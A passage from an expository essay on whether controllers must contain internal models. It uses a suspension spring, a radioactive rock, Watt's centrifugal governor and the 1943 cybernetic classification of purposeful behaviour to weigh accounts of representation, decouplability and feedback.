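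Psychologists, neuroscientists and roboticists have cited this theorem, or Conant and Ashby's, as proof that a brain or a robot must contain a model of the world. Some of them mean much more by "model" than either theorem requires. One group of psychologists, for instance, meant something a brain could use to simulate possible futures.

### A spring that follows the ground

Suppose a bicycle with front suspension rides over bumpy ground. The ground under the front wheel is the source, the spring is the controller and the frame is the plant. Let H be the height of the ground in centimetres and ΔH the change in height by the next step. Thobani stipulates a rule under which the ground gradually levels off:

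H′ = H + ΔH
ΔH′ = ΔH/2 if ΔH is at least 0.1 in size, and 0 otherwise

He also stipulates that the spring has a different length at each height of the ground, but he doesn't specify the lengths. Suppose the spring is 200 mm long at height zero and 5 mm shorter for each centimetre the ground rises.

| Step | Height H (cm) | Next change ΔH | Spring length L (mm) | Next change ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
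| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 200 | −4 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 196 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 194 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 193 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 192.5 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.55 | 0 | 192.25 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.55 | 0 | 192.25 | 0 |

The spring's two columns follow a rule of their own, in which ΔL halves until it is smaller than 0.5. Anyone who knew the spring's state at step 0 could work out every later length, and from the lengths every later height. The example meets all the conditions of the theorem:

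- Regulation succeeds, because the frame counts as being in a good state when it is neither rising nor falling, and from step 5 on it stays level.
- Each source state goes with one state of the whole system, because the ground's height and slope fix the state of the spring and the frame.
- The spring is autonomous in the good states, because on level ground the force on it is constant and its next length equals its present one.
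- The source is detectable, because grounds that start with different heights or slopes produce different sequences of lengths.

The example is partly artificial. A real spring carries the same weight on a plateau as in a valley, so on level ground it would return to the same length at any altitude. The spring also does none of the levelling, since the ground flattens out by itself. But the theorem only requires that the plant end up in a good state, whatever the cause.

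Thobani gives two reasons why the spring is not a model. Nothing uses the spring's length to predict the ground, because the length matches the height only as a by-product of the ground pushing on the wheel. The spring also can't run offline (without input from the source). If someone lifts the wheel, the spring returns to its unloaded length and loses the information about the ground's height. By contrast, the integral controller in a heated room keeps its stored value when someone cuts the thermometer's wire.

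The spring's rule for ΔL is therefore misleading, because it describes the spring correctly only while the ground follows a matching rule. If there is a stone on the path, the spring will follow the stone. One could exclude the spring with a stricter version of autonomy, which requires more than a rule that happens to fit: the source must have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani replies that people who cite the theorem rarely check whether their own cases meet this requirement, and that the rock still meets it.

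### A rock that keeps time with the waves

The method comes from a debate about whether a rock can implement a computer program. The philosopher David Chalmers contributed to this debate in 1996. Thobani imagines alternating high and low waves reaching a beach at regular intervals.

1. The initial wave moves the rock. A high wave throws it up the beach, out of reach of the sea, and a low wave drags it down to the seabed. The rock stays there, so its location is a lasting record of the initial wave. This step provides detectability.
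2. The rock is radioactive, and its steady decay shows how much time has passed, and therefore how many waves have come. Later waves affect neither the decay nor the location, so the rock is autonomous even in the stricter, causal sense.
3. The location and the number of waves together determine what the sea is doing now. One can therefore regroup the rock's states by the wave that goes with each.

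| Waves since the initial one | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | Low |
| 1 | Low | High |
| 2 | High | Low |
| 3 | Low | High |

Group A contains every state that occurs with a high wave, meaning that the rock is on the beach after an even number of waves or on the seabed after an odd number. Group B contains the rest. The rock moves from one group to the other with each wave, and it is in group A exactly when the wave is high. This is the one-to-one correspondence that the theorem requires. The rock regulates nothing, but the regulation condition holds trivially if every state counts as good.

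The same method works for any source that follows a fixed rule. One can calculate the source's present state from its starting state and the time elapsed, then group all the controller states that give the same answer. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation of the theorem, similarly states that if two systems evolve together and one is autonomous, they mirror each other at some level of grouping.

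The mark left by the initial wave is needed only because that wave may be high or low. If it were always high, the rock's decay would be enough, and so would any other clock that never repeats a state, even one the sea had never touched. The criteria can therefore be met without any influence from the source, so one-way influence can't explain why they are too weak.

### What the spring and the rock lack

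The spring and the rock fail in opposite ways. The spring tracks every change in the ground, but it isn't decouplable because it stops matching the ground as soon as they lose contact. The rock is decouplable because it can go on matching a regular sea indefinitely, but it no longer tracks the sea after the initial wave. If one wave failed to arrive, the rock would be out of step from then on.

Thobani thinks that both lack a user. He requires a model's variables to serve as predictions about the target, and an agent to be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. Nothing about the rock uses predictions in this way. He adds that even a person would struggle to use the rock, because the groups of states are defined by the waves. The decay never repeats a state, so a list of the states in each group would be infinitely long, and the states in a group may have nothing else in common.

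That argument works for a complicated source, but it is too strong for this sea. Anyone who can measure the decay and tell odd numbers from even could read the rock without looking at the water, but they would already have to know that the waves alternate. The knowledge of how the sea changes is then in the reader's method, and the rock supplies only the time and a record of one wave. By contrast, reading the spring with the formula H = (200 − L)/5 requires no information about how the ground changes.

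To see whether one-way influence is part of the fault, suppose the bicycle is heavy enough to flatten the ground slightly, and the rock on the seabed lowers each wave a little. The influence now runs both ways, but the spring and the rock are no better as models. The integral controller cannot affect the heat coming in from outside, but it uses its running total to set the cooling. Thobani's requirement that a model be used counts in favour of the integral controller, and it doesn't require any influence on the thing modelled.

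Thobani's requirement is also controversial among some enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its surroundings. They hold that an organism's whole pattern of action is a model of its environment, with no need for an inner representation. He answers that anyone who uses "model" this broadly needs some other way to exclude rocks and springs.

### Harwood's repairs

Alfred Harwood, who described the two unconnected clocks in Aberystwyth and Brighton, asked whether the principle could become a selection theorem for agents. He accepts the proof, and he thinks that the version for linear systems describes regulators that engineers really use. But he lists seven changes that the abstract version would need:

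- allow a controller to keep correcting itself while it is in good states;
- require a causal link, so that a change in the world changes the model;
- make the conditions harder to meet, so that rocks no longer qualify;
- require a model of bad states as well as good ones;
- require optimisation, meaning that the controller steers from bad states to good ones;
- allow the environment to be random;
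- include the controller's actions explicitly.

Harwood acknowledges that many of these overlap. For example, a controller that runs by itself cannot follow a random source, so allowing randomness also means allowing correction and requiring a causal link. He considers keeping the autonomy condition by treating small errors as zero, but doubts that this would work for every system, since small errors grow in some.

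Requiring a causal link excludes the two clocks. It also excludes the rock, but only if the experimenter changes a wave after the initial one. Changing the initial wave changes where the rock ends up, so an experimenter who changed only that wave would conclude that the rock responds to the sea. Changing any later wave would show that it doesn't.

The spring, however, passes almost every test on the list. It responds when someone puts a plank under the wheel, it copes with random ground, and it follows rough ground as well as level ground. It also acts on the frame. If the suspension has a damper, it returns the frame to its resting height after a bump. This meets the loosest definition of optimisation, which is moving from a large set of states into a small one. Harwood's repairs bring the theorem closer to describing regulators, but a spring can still count as one.

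The requirement that the controller act makes sense only if it means acting on the plant. If the controller had to act on the source, the theorem would exclude the integral controller and every other case engineers developed the theorem for.

An intervention also shows only that an influence exists, not whether it is beneficial. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, measure influence by flipping one randomly chosen bit of a system and checking which other parts respond. They construct controllers that score identically on this measure but have opposite results. This could happen, for example, if a task requires the output to equal the input. A controller that copies the input always succeeds and one that reverses it always fails, yet flipping the input flips the output of both.

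LuValle and colleagues prove that successful regulation requires information to reach the controller's output when disturbances are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other route to the output. They measure influence in both directions across the boundary between a system and its surroundings. They do not rule out agency when more influence runs inward than outward.

### A theorem or a definition

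A reader of *The Internal Model Principle* complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The reply was that this is roughly right, and that the theorem is interesting because of Wonham's claim that real controllers meet its assumptions when they work properly.

A later post from the Dovetail research fellowship, where Harwood's list also came from, takes the complaint further. It drops the conditions on feedback and detectability and directly assumes what they were used to prove, that different states of the whole system go with different controller states. The theorem then establishes only that if each state has its own label, the system's changes of state can be copied onto the labels. By that standard, a list of new names for the system's states would contain a model of the system. The post therefore suggests treating the principle as a definition of "internal model" instead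 of a discovery about controllers.

It then proposes a different definition, based on what a controller would do. For each state of the whole system, the controller's plan is the state it would go to next. The plan rules out any next state of the whole system in which the controller is in a different state. The more possibilities the plans rule out, the more the controller contains about how the world works. If the plans leave only one next state of the whole system in each case, the controller is an exact model.

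Suppose two clocks each have only two positions, 0 and 1, and both move at every tick. If both are at 0, the first clock will go to 1. Knowing only this leaves two possible next states for the pair, one with the second clock at 0 and one with it at 1. To determine which is correct, we also need to know that the clocks always agree.

The rock gives the same result. It decays a little and stays where it is whatever the sea does, so by itself it leaves both kinds of wave possible. Ruling one out requires assuming that the rock and the sea stay in step, which is what the rock was supposed to show. The definition is useful because it exposes this added assumption. But the spring counts as an exact model, since its next length always determines the next height. The post concedes that its conditions are still easy to satisfy and don't yet require the controller to achieve anything.

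### Running without the source

The most direct way to exclude the spring is to require decouplability, which the philosopher Rick Grush made central to his account of representation. *Representation 1*, a set of UC San Diego course slides, describes his 1997 distinction between presentations and representations. A presentation carries information about its target through a continuing link, while a representation is something a system uses offline to try out possible actions. His example of a representation is a second chessboard where a player tests moves before making them in the real game.

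*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) applies the idea to the brain. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to an emulator, a circuit that responds to commands much as the body does. The emulator predicts the resulting sensory feedback, and its prediction can arrive before the real feedback does. The brain can also drive the emulator alone, with the muscles inactive, and Grush thinks this is what happens when people imagine a movement.

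Decouplability need not be all or nothing, since in Grush's account an emulator can be coupled to its target to any degree. He treats the emulator as part of a Kalman filter, a kind of observer whose correction gain depends on how reliable its prediction is compared with the sensors. The system depends entirely on the incoming signal if the filter applies the whole correction, while the emulator runs on its own law and the copied commands if the filter applies none. Thobani also thinks a weaker degree of decouplability might be enough, since a controller that depends on error feedback is never completely cut off from its source.

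The brain does affect the body, which is Grush's main example. But he points out that Kalman filters have no essential connection with control, and running a model offline doesn't require affecting its source either and, if anything, requires less causal contact with it.

By itself, though, decouplability would count the rock as a representation, since it mirrors the waves without being influenced by the sea. Grush's definition excludes the rock because it also requires that the system use the representation to test possible actions. That requirement is strict enough to exclude the daily clock of a cyanobacterium as well, since the cell doesn't use the clock to compare plans. The UC San Diego slides suggest a less strict division, in which a system builds representations out of presentations that it takes offline. The earlier causal link would then explain what the representation is about.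 Grush's definition leaves that question open, since something used offline no longer carries information from its target.

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, combines decouplability with three other conditions. The representation must resemble its target in structure, it must guide action, and the system must be able to detect when the representation is wrong. His example, taken from William Ramsey, is a self-driving car on an S-shaped track. The car contains a groove of the same shape. As the car advances, a rudder moves along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the car gets round the bends only if the groove matches the track.

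While the car drives, the track does not directly affect the groove or the steering wheel. Gładziejewski calls this weak decouplability, because the car as a whole is still in contact with the track. For strong decouplability, the groove would have to be useful even when the whole car was cut off from the track. This would be possible if the car carried a miniature of itself and used it to test different grooves on a miniature track before setting off.

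Resemblance and action guidance do not make something a representation unless it is also decouplable. A key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, but nobody thinks the key represents the lock. The spring does not count as a representation for the same reason, since it works only while the ground is pushing on it. The rock does not count because it does not guide any action.

The condition on detecting errors reintroduces feedback into the account. Gładziejewski borrows this condition from Mark Bickhard, who argued that an organism can't step outside itself to compare its representation with the world. It can, however, notice that an action has failed. This requires a loop between the system's actions and their results, although the source may be outside the loop. A sailor who relies on a wrong tide table will discover the mistake when the boat runs aground, even though neither the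 sailor nor the boat affects the tide.

Action is probably unnecessary even for this, because an observer in the engineering sense corrects its own errors without acting on anything. Bickhard could reply that the observer only compares one internal signal with another, and that the sensor may be at fault. But an action can also fail for reasons unrelated to the representation, as when a boat with a correct tide table runs aground because its rudder is broken.

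### Scrambling the information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose testing whether a system's information about its environment helps the system continue to exist. The test requires neither resemblance nor a separate user. To run it, one breaks the correlation between the system and its environment and leaves everything else unchanged.

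One of their examples is a rock. Rocks swapped between fields will be just as intact a year later, so any information a rock has about its field does not help it last. The same is true of hurricanes over an hour, as long as each hurricane's new surroundings still have warm water below and cool air above. But a bird that hides food and is moved to another forest no longer knows where any food is, and is more likely to die within the year.

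The test has a precise form. Let V be the system's viability, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually take to be the negative of its entropy, since a living thing can stay alive only in a small share of its possible states. The value of the information is

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

The value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. To measure how much of the information matters, one scrambles as much of it as possible without lowering viability, then counts the bits that remain. In one of their examples, an animal has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only one, which of two places contains food, affects its survival. That bit is the animal's only semantic, or meaningful, information. According to *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of this research, adding noise to a simulated forager's senses similarly showed that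 some of its correlations with the environment had no effect on its survival.

Thobani's rock fails this test because pairing it with a different sea would not make it crumble sooner. His spring also fails, because a spring moved to different ground adjusts immediately and lasts about as long. Passing the test doesn't require influencing the source. Patricia DeCoursey's chipmunks, which survived less well without their internal clocks, come close to a test case, and they have no effect on the sun.

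The result depends heavily on what one counts as the system. The heater that reads only the weather faces three equally likely kinds of weather and has a setting that cancels each one exactly. If the system is the heater alone, scrambling its information does not reduce its viability, because the metal lasts just as long with the wrong setting. If the system also includes the room, let viability, V, be the negative entropy of the room's temperature. With the information intact, the entropy is zero. If each day's setting suits some other, randomly chosen day, the entropy rises to 2.197 bits. Scrambling the heater's 1.585 bits of information about the weather therefore lowers viability by 2.197 bits, although the heater has no effect on the weather under either definition of the system.

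Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that the researcher chooses the system, the period of time and the measure of viability, though they suggest one might choose the first two to maximize the semantic information found. They also list drawbacks of using entropy, including that a system could turn into something quite different without its entropy rising.

A more serious difficulty is that the test makes all meaning depend on survival. The astronomer's knowledge of a distant galaxy is also a counterexample here, because it probably doesn't affect how long the astronomer lives. The scrambling test seems better as a measure of how useful information is to an organism than as a definition of representation.

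### Use and history

Two older philosophical accounts base the answer on why a state is there. In 1988 Fred Dretske proposed that an internal state represents a condition if the two vary together lawfully and this explains the state's job in the system. In a thermostat, a strip made of two metals has the job of switching the furnace because it bends with the temperature, so on Dretske's account it represents the temperature.

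This excludes the rock, since its match with the waves doesn't explain any job, but it may not exclude the spring. A suspension spring has its job because it shortens when the wheel rises, and a rod that stayed the same length would be useless. Ramsey's objection to accounts of this kind applies to the spring. A part that varies reliably with one thing and passes the effect on to another may be only a link in a causal chain, without representing anything.

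Ruth Millikan's account starts with the consumer, the part of the system that uses the state. Roughly, a state represents whatever had to be true for the consumer to succeed on the past occasions that explain why the arrangement exists. A frog snaps at small dark spots because its ancestors caught flies that way. The spot's effect on the frog's eye therefore represents a fly, even when the spot is a thrown pellet. The state can be false because its meaning comes from what made the response useful in the past, not from what is causing the state now. A bicycle spring has no consumer, because its shortening is itself the work and no separate part uses its length for a further task.

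On both accounts, a state can exist because of its past consequences even if influence now runs only one way. In the case of cyanobacteria, those consequences were the extra descendants left by cells with well-timed clocks, and they included no effect on the sun. Dretske gave a similar role to learning, which can connect an internal state to a behaviour within one lifetime because the behaviour has had good results.

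Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject accounts based on natural selection for their own purposes. These accounts don't cover things that never evolved, such as a synthetic organism, and they make the meaning of a state depend on its past instead of on what the system does now. If a laboratory assembled a cell identical to a cyanobacterium, its clock would at first have no evolutionary history and so, on these accounts, would represent nothing. One could answer that the designers' reasons for including the clock take the place of selection, as they do for a thermostat, but a cell that came together by chance would have no designers.

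The two approaches also disagree about an ordinary cyanobacterium whose clock is running in constant light. On a historical account, the clock still represents a time of day, even though the cell's surroundings no longer change with the time of day. The clock has no semantic information about the light on the scrambling test, because constant light has no variation for it to carry information about.

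## The Watt governor with and without its throttle link

A steam engine slows down when it has to drive an extra loom and speeds up when someone disconnects one. James Watt's centrifugal governor compensates by changing the supply of steam. The governor responds to the engine's speed and also alters it, so influence runs both ways. It acts on the engine only through a mechanical link to the throttle valve. Without the link, it would still respond to the speed but could no longer change it, so comparing the governor with and without the link shows what feedback adds.

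### How the arms and the engine affect each other

The engine turns a vertical spindle that has two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms rise. Rising arms partly close the throttle valve, and falling arms open it.

Let θ be the angle between an arm and the spindle, Ω the spindle's speed in radians a second, l the length of an arm, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction. One prime marks a rate of change, and two primes mark an acceleration. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, uses an equation of this form:

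θ″ = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

The three terms on the right are the outward pull of the rotation, gravity and friction. Once the arms have settled, the outward pull balances gravity, so

cos θ = g / (lΩ²).

With arms 0.5 m long, the arm angle is about 38 degrees at a spindle speed of 5 radians a second and about 57 degrees at 6 radians a second. Below 4.43 radians a second the arms hang straight down, so the angle is the same at all those speeds.

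The arms also have their own feedback loop. If someone lifts them while the spindle keeps turning at 5 radians a second, gravity outweighs the outward pull and they fall back to 38 degrees. In this loop, the arms' position and motion affect each other, and the engine is not involved.

The engine has its own equation, which Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, take from the standard textbook treatment. If the spindle turns at the same speed as the engine, it is

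IΩ′ = k cos θ − G.

Here, I is the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed, k is the turning force of the steam when the valve is fully open, and G is the load. The speed stops changing when cos θ = G/k. With a load of 78.5% of k, the arms settle at 38 degrees and the spindle at 5 radians a second. If someone disconnects a few looms and the load falls to 54.5% of k, the arms settle at 57 degrees and the spindle at 6 radians a second.

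So the governor limits changes in speed without preventing them. Weinberger points out that it could not keep the speed constant, though many descriptions say it does, because the valve moves only if the arms move, and the arms move only if the speed changes. It is a proportional controller, like the one that left a heated room slightly too warm. Weinberger thinks its neglected achievement is matching the steam supply to the load.

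### Van Gelder's argument and Bechtel's reply

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that cognition might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computerised governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's device does the same job without these separate steps. Van Gelder thought it misleading, though tempting, to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed.

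Van Gelder's deepest reason for denying that the arm angle represents the engine's speed was that the two are "at all times both determined by, and determining, each other's behavior". He argued that representation is too simple a concept for such a relationship. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel replied that one thing can stand in for another and also help to change it. He held that the angle represents the speed because the valve uses the angle. A flywheel's speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the spindle and arms to turn the speed into a position that can.

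Van Gelder also argued that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and that correlation is not enough to make something a representation. Bechtel answered that these explanations do describe the arms as standing in for the speed, even though they don't use the word "representation". He agreed that correlation is not enough, so his account also requires something that uses the stand-in.

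Van Gelder's remaining argument was that the angle correlates with the speed only at equilibrium, because the arms lag behind. Bechtel replied that a representation can be late or wrong. But the engine's equation creates a bigger problem than delay. Suppose the load is constant and the speed is swinging above and below its settled value. At the top and bottom of each swing, the speed is momentarily constant, so cos θ must equal G/k. The arms are therefore at the same angle when the engine is fastest and when it is slowest, so the angle can't be used to tell these extremes apart.

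The loop itself can therefore make the angle an unreliable indicator of the speed. This doesn't refute Bechtel, since his account allows for error, and in a well-damped governor the swings soon die away.

*Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that most of the discomfort with Bechtel's view has another source, which is that the governor's parts all act on each other by force. If so, the problem is separate from feedback. One could replace the rod to the throttle with a sensor that measures the arms' angle and a motor that moves the valve. The arms would then exert no force on the valve, but the loop through the engine would be unchanged.

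### Cutting the link

With the arms disconnected from the valve, the valve stays where it was when the arms stood at 38 degrees. If full steam would accelerate the unloaded engine at 1 radian per second squared, then when the load falls from 78.5% to 54.5%, the steam exceeds what the load needs and the engine accelerates at 0.24 radians per second squared.

| | Before the load falls | Link in place, settled | Link cut, 10 seconds later |
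|---|---|---|---|
| Load (% of full steam) | 78.5 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Steam supplied (%) | 78.5 | 54.5 | 78.5 |
| Spindle speed (radians a second) | 5 | 6 | 7.4 and rising |
| Arm angle (degrees) | 38 | 57 | 69 and rising |

With the throttle link cut, the arms still affect the engine slightly, because the balls are harder to turn when they swing further out. The engine's equation omits this effect, which is negligible with a heavy flywheel, so in the model influence now runs only from the engine to the arms.

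Without the throttle link, the governor no longer regulates the engine's speed, but the angle of the arms still indicates it, and the arms still return to the angle for that speed if someone moves them. In one respect they track the speed more reliably than before, because they settle at any steady speed as long as there is some friction. With the link in place and the original load, small swings die away only if the friction r is greater than 2G/(IΩ), which here is 0.31 per second. With less friction, the swings in engine speed and arm angle grow.

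Van Gelder's deepest objection no longer applies once the throttle link is cut, because the engine speed still determines the arm angle but the angle no longer affects the speed. He would hardly want to say that breaking the governor turned its arm angle into a representation. He can avoid this conclusion because his definition requires a representation to help a system behave appropriately towards whatever it stands in for, and the disconnected arms don't do this. He can therefore deny that the angle represents the speed in either governor, but he needs a different reason for each.

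A third version of the device poses a harder problem for van Gelder's view. In this version, the arms control a valve that sends more cooling water to the engine's bearings at higher speeds, and the water doesn't affect the speed. Influence between engine and arms is still one-way, but now the valve uses the arms' angle. If van Gelder accepts that this angle represents the speed, he has to say that moving the rod from the water valve back to the throttle would stop it from doing so. That is hard to defend, because the angle guides a valve in both cases.

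Bechtel can say that the angle represents the speed whether it controls the water or the steam. The device with no valve is harder for him. He thinks a part's function comes from the selection or design that put it there, so the arms of a disconnected governor may keep the function of indicating speed to a valve. An identical pair of arms built as an ornament would have no such function. But Bechtel also quotes the computer scientist Allen Newell, who says that a symbol stands for something relative to a process that takes the symbol as input. By this definition, the angle stood for the speed while the valve took it as input, but once the link is cut, it stands for nothing unless someone reads it. Neither answer depends on whether the engine and the arms form a loop.

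Accounts based on decoupling would rule out all three versions, since the arms drop as soon as the spindle stops. *Representation and “reliable presence”* argues against such accounts, partly because "decoupling" has several meanings, and favors defining representation by function, as Bechtel does.

### What the loop adds to the angle

The arm angle tracks the engine's speed with or without feedback, but feedback changes what else the angle indicates. Once the intact governor has settled, cos θ = G/k, so an angle of 57 degrees indicates a load of 54.5%. The load is a source the governor cannot affect, because the people running the looms decide how many to connect. With the throttle link cut, the arms also pass through 57 degrees as the engine accelerates, but would do so under any load light enough for the engine to keep speeding up.

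Weinberger's causal graphs show how the loop creates this correspondence. While the governor is adjusting, the engine's speed determines how the arms move. Once the governor has settled, the load determines the steam, the steam determines the arm angle, and the angle determines the speed. The graphs separate the governor's fast and slow effects, whereas van Gelder described everything in it as influencing everything else at once.

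Changing the arm length shows the difference the throttle link makes. If 0.4 m arms replace the 0.5 m ones at the original load, the intact governor still settles at 38 degrees, but the speed rises from 5 to about 5.6 radians a second. If the link is cut and a motor holds the spindle at 5 radians a second, the same replacement lowers the arms to about 11 degrees. With the link intact, the load fixes the settled angle, and arm length changes only the speed.

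This added correspondence depends on the engine. If friction in the engine grew with speed, each load could lead to a different steady speed with the valve fixed. The arms would then indicate the load even after the throttle link was cut. In the idealised engine above, only the feedback loop makes the angle of the arms vary with the load.

### The governor as a system that makes inferences

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. An agent can revise its estimate to fit what it observes, or act so that what it observes fits the estimate. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg applied the theory to the governor because people usually cite the governor as an example of a system that needs no representations.

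They describe the governor as if it observed its own arm angle and assumed that the angle came from a hidden quantity x:

θ = x + noise
x′ = −α(x − θ₀) + noise

Here θ₀ is the angle at which the governor settles under the present load, and α is how quickly x is assumed to return to θ₀. These two lines are the generative model, the assumed account of how the observations arise.

1. Each possible estimate of x has a cost, called free energy. It is roughly the sum of two squared errors: how far the estimate is from the observed angle, and how badly it fits the assumed return to θ₀. Weights on the two errors reflect how much noise the model assumes in each.
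2. The estimate changes in whatever direction lowers the cost. If α is very large, it goes almost immediately to θ₀, wherever the arms are.
3. Action has to remove the error that remains, which is the difference between θ and θ₀.
4. With suitable values for the other constants, the rate of action becomes −(k/I) sin θ₀ · (θ − θ₀). This is the engine's own equation for small changes in speed.

One can describe an ordinary governor as inferring and acting, but Baltieri and colleagues warn that looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a category mistake. The noise terms and the value of α are part of an observer's description. A scientist can use the model to represent the engine, but the governor doesn't use it that way.

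The cut device supports their warning. Without the link, action can't reduce the error, so only a change in the estimate can. The estimate settles at a weighted average of the observed angle and θ₀, and the weight on θ₀ grows with α². Ten seconds after the load falls, the arms are at 69 degrees and θ₀ is 57 degrees. An observer who keeps α large must say that the governor is still convinced the arms are at 57 degrees. If the observer picks a small α, which Baltieri and colleagues associate with passive perception, the estimate follows the arms to 69. The governor's physical construction doesn't favour either choice of α. θ₀ also depends on the load, which the governor never measures directly.

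On this description, the regulating governor's estimate stays at the angle the arms ought to have, and its action brings the arms to that angle. In the passive case the estimate follows the arms, so the regulating governor doesn't have the more accurate estimate.

Some researchers distinguish between being a model and having one. According to *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), the governor is at most a model of its environment from an outside observer's point of view, whereas a brain may have a model that it uses to make predictions. The commentary proposes that saying a system has a model is warranted if this leads to new, testable predictions. The governor seems to fail this test with or without its throttle link, because the equations for the arms and the engine already predict its behavior.

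### Good sets and regulating sets

Baltieri and colleagues chose constants to fit a single machine. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* uses the interpretation maps described earlier to prove a general result about interpreting regulators as having beliefs. It defines regulation with two sets of joint states, where a joint state gives the states of both the agent and its environment.

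- The good set contains the joint states that an observer counts as acceptable.
- A regulating set is a non-empty part of the good set that the two systems never leave once they are in it.

The agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists. An observer then picks one and reads the agent's beliefs from it. The agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with the agent's current state.

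A simplified governor shows how this works. Let the engine's speed v be a whole number, with 0 as the desired speed, and let the arms be low (x = −1), level (x = 0) or high (x = 1). Under a light load, the speed changes at each step by the rule

v′ = v + 1 − x,

where v′ is now the next speed. The arms then go low, level or high depending on whether the new speed is below, at or above 0. Suppose that the good set contains every joint state in which the speed is −1, 0 or 1. From the desired speed with level arms, the engine speeds up to 1, the arms go high, and both stay there. Like the real governor, this one runs slightly fast under a light load.

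One regulating set contains only the joint states in which the arm position equals the speed. The largest regulating set also includes some states in which the two differ, because those mismatches correct themselves before the speed goes out of range. The two sets give the arms different beliefs about the speed, as the middle columns of the table show.

| Arms | Believed speed if the two must match | Believed speed, largest regulating set | Believed speed with the link cut |
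|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1 | −1 | Any below 0 |
| Level | 0 | −1 or 0 | 0 |
| High | 1 | −1, 0 or 1 | Any above 0 |

The beliefs update consistently in both cases. The systems never leave the set, so any speed that the set pairs with the present arm position leads to a speed that it pairs with the next one. An agent that updates consistently may forget information, but it may not rule out a state that its earlier beliefs and its observation leave open. The paper proves that never leaving the set and updating consistently are equivalent.

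The full theorem also includes the goal. Since a regulating set lies inside the good set, every state that the agent considers possible is acceptable. An observer can therefore describe a good regulator as an agent that always correctly believes its goal is satisfied. Conversely, an agent that fits this description is a good regulator.

If someone cuts the link and leaves the valve in its level position, the rule becomes v′ = v + 1. The speed eventually leaves the acceptable range from any starting point, so no regulating set exists and the theorem doesn't apply. The beliefs in the last column still update consistently, because consistency requires only a set that the systems never leave, whether or not that set is good. So the cut governor has beliefs in this sense even though it can't keep the speed in range. When its arms are high, it doesn't believe that its goal is satisfied, because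 some of the speeds it considers possible are too high.

The beliefs that the theorem provides can be trivial, as with the doorstop. The paper contrasts the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs change with each clue. It attributes the difference to the complex feedback between the detective and the surroundings. Feedback may be necessary for the detective's questioning, but beliefs can change without it. The cut governor's beliefs change whenever its arms move, though nothing it does affects the engine.

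### Which system is the agent

The definitions treat the agent and the environment almost identically. Both sets consist of joint states, and the only formal difference is that the agent produces its output before the environment responds. The paper describes this order as a modelling choice that small changes could reverse. An observer could therefore use the same regulating set to treat the engine as the agent and attribute beliefs about the arms to it. In the set where arms and speed match, an engine running at speed 1 "believes" that the arms are high. Baltieri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that in their own account the engine could equally be an agent controlling its observations of the governor.

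The paper accepts this consequence. Calling one side the agent is a stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a way of treating a system in order to understand it. The observer chooses where the agent ends, what it is trying to achieve and how it achieves it. The paper suggests ways to reduce the observer's role, such as comparing every possible choice or defining the good set as the states in which the system still exists. The second suggestion might wrongly favour the steam engine as the agent. An engine that runs too fast can break, whereas a disconnected governor may last for years, so the engine's survival depends more on the governor's success than the governor's own survival does.

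Under the formal criterion, cutting the link doesn't settle which side has the beliefs, even though influence now runs only from the engine to the arms. When the engine runs fast, an observer can still interpret it as believing that the arms are high, and the belief is still true because the engine pushes them up.

An intervention does distinguish the two. If someone changes the engine's speed, the arms move to a new angle. If someone lifts the arms, the engine's speed stays the same, and the belief attributed to the engine may be false until the arms fall back. So the arms track the engine. Baltieri and colleagues mention another proposal, which defines an agent partly by an asymmetry in its interaction with its environment, but leave it for later work. If the asymmetry meant only that the agent drives its environment, the engine would be the agent here, and the arms that track it would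 be its environment.

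## A snake's strike and a homing torpedo

Watt's governor corrects the engine for as long as it runs. A snake striking at a frog can't correct its movement, because the strike ends before a new signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The example comes from Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the paper that made the feedback account of purpose famous. They also give a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a purposeful machine. They counted the snake's strike as purposeful too, although nothing from the frog guides it once it has begun, so even they didn't simply equate purpose with feedback.

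### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and his co-authors classify an object's behaviour by its inputs and outputs and ignore how the object works. Each step of the classification defines a narrower class of behaviour.

1. Behaviour is any change of an object in relation to its surroundings.
2. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, which uses the energy of the air.
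3. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else.
4. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if feedback from the goal guides it while it is under way. The torpedo's behaviour is teleological and the snake's strike is not.
5. Teleological behaviour is predictive if it aims at where the goal will be. An amoeba merely follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going.

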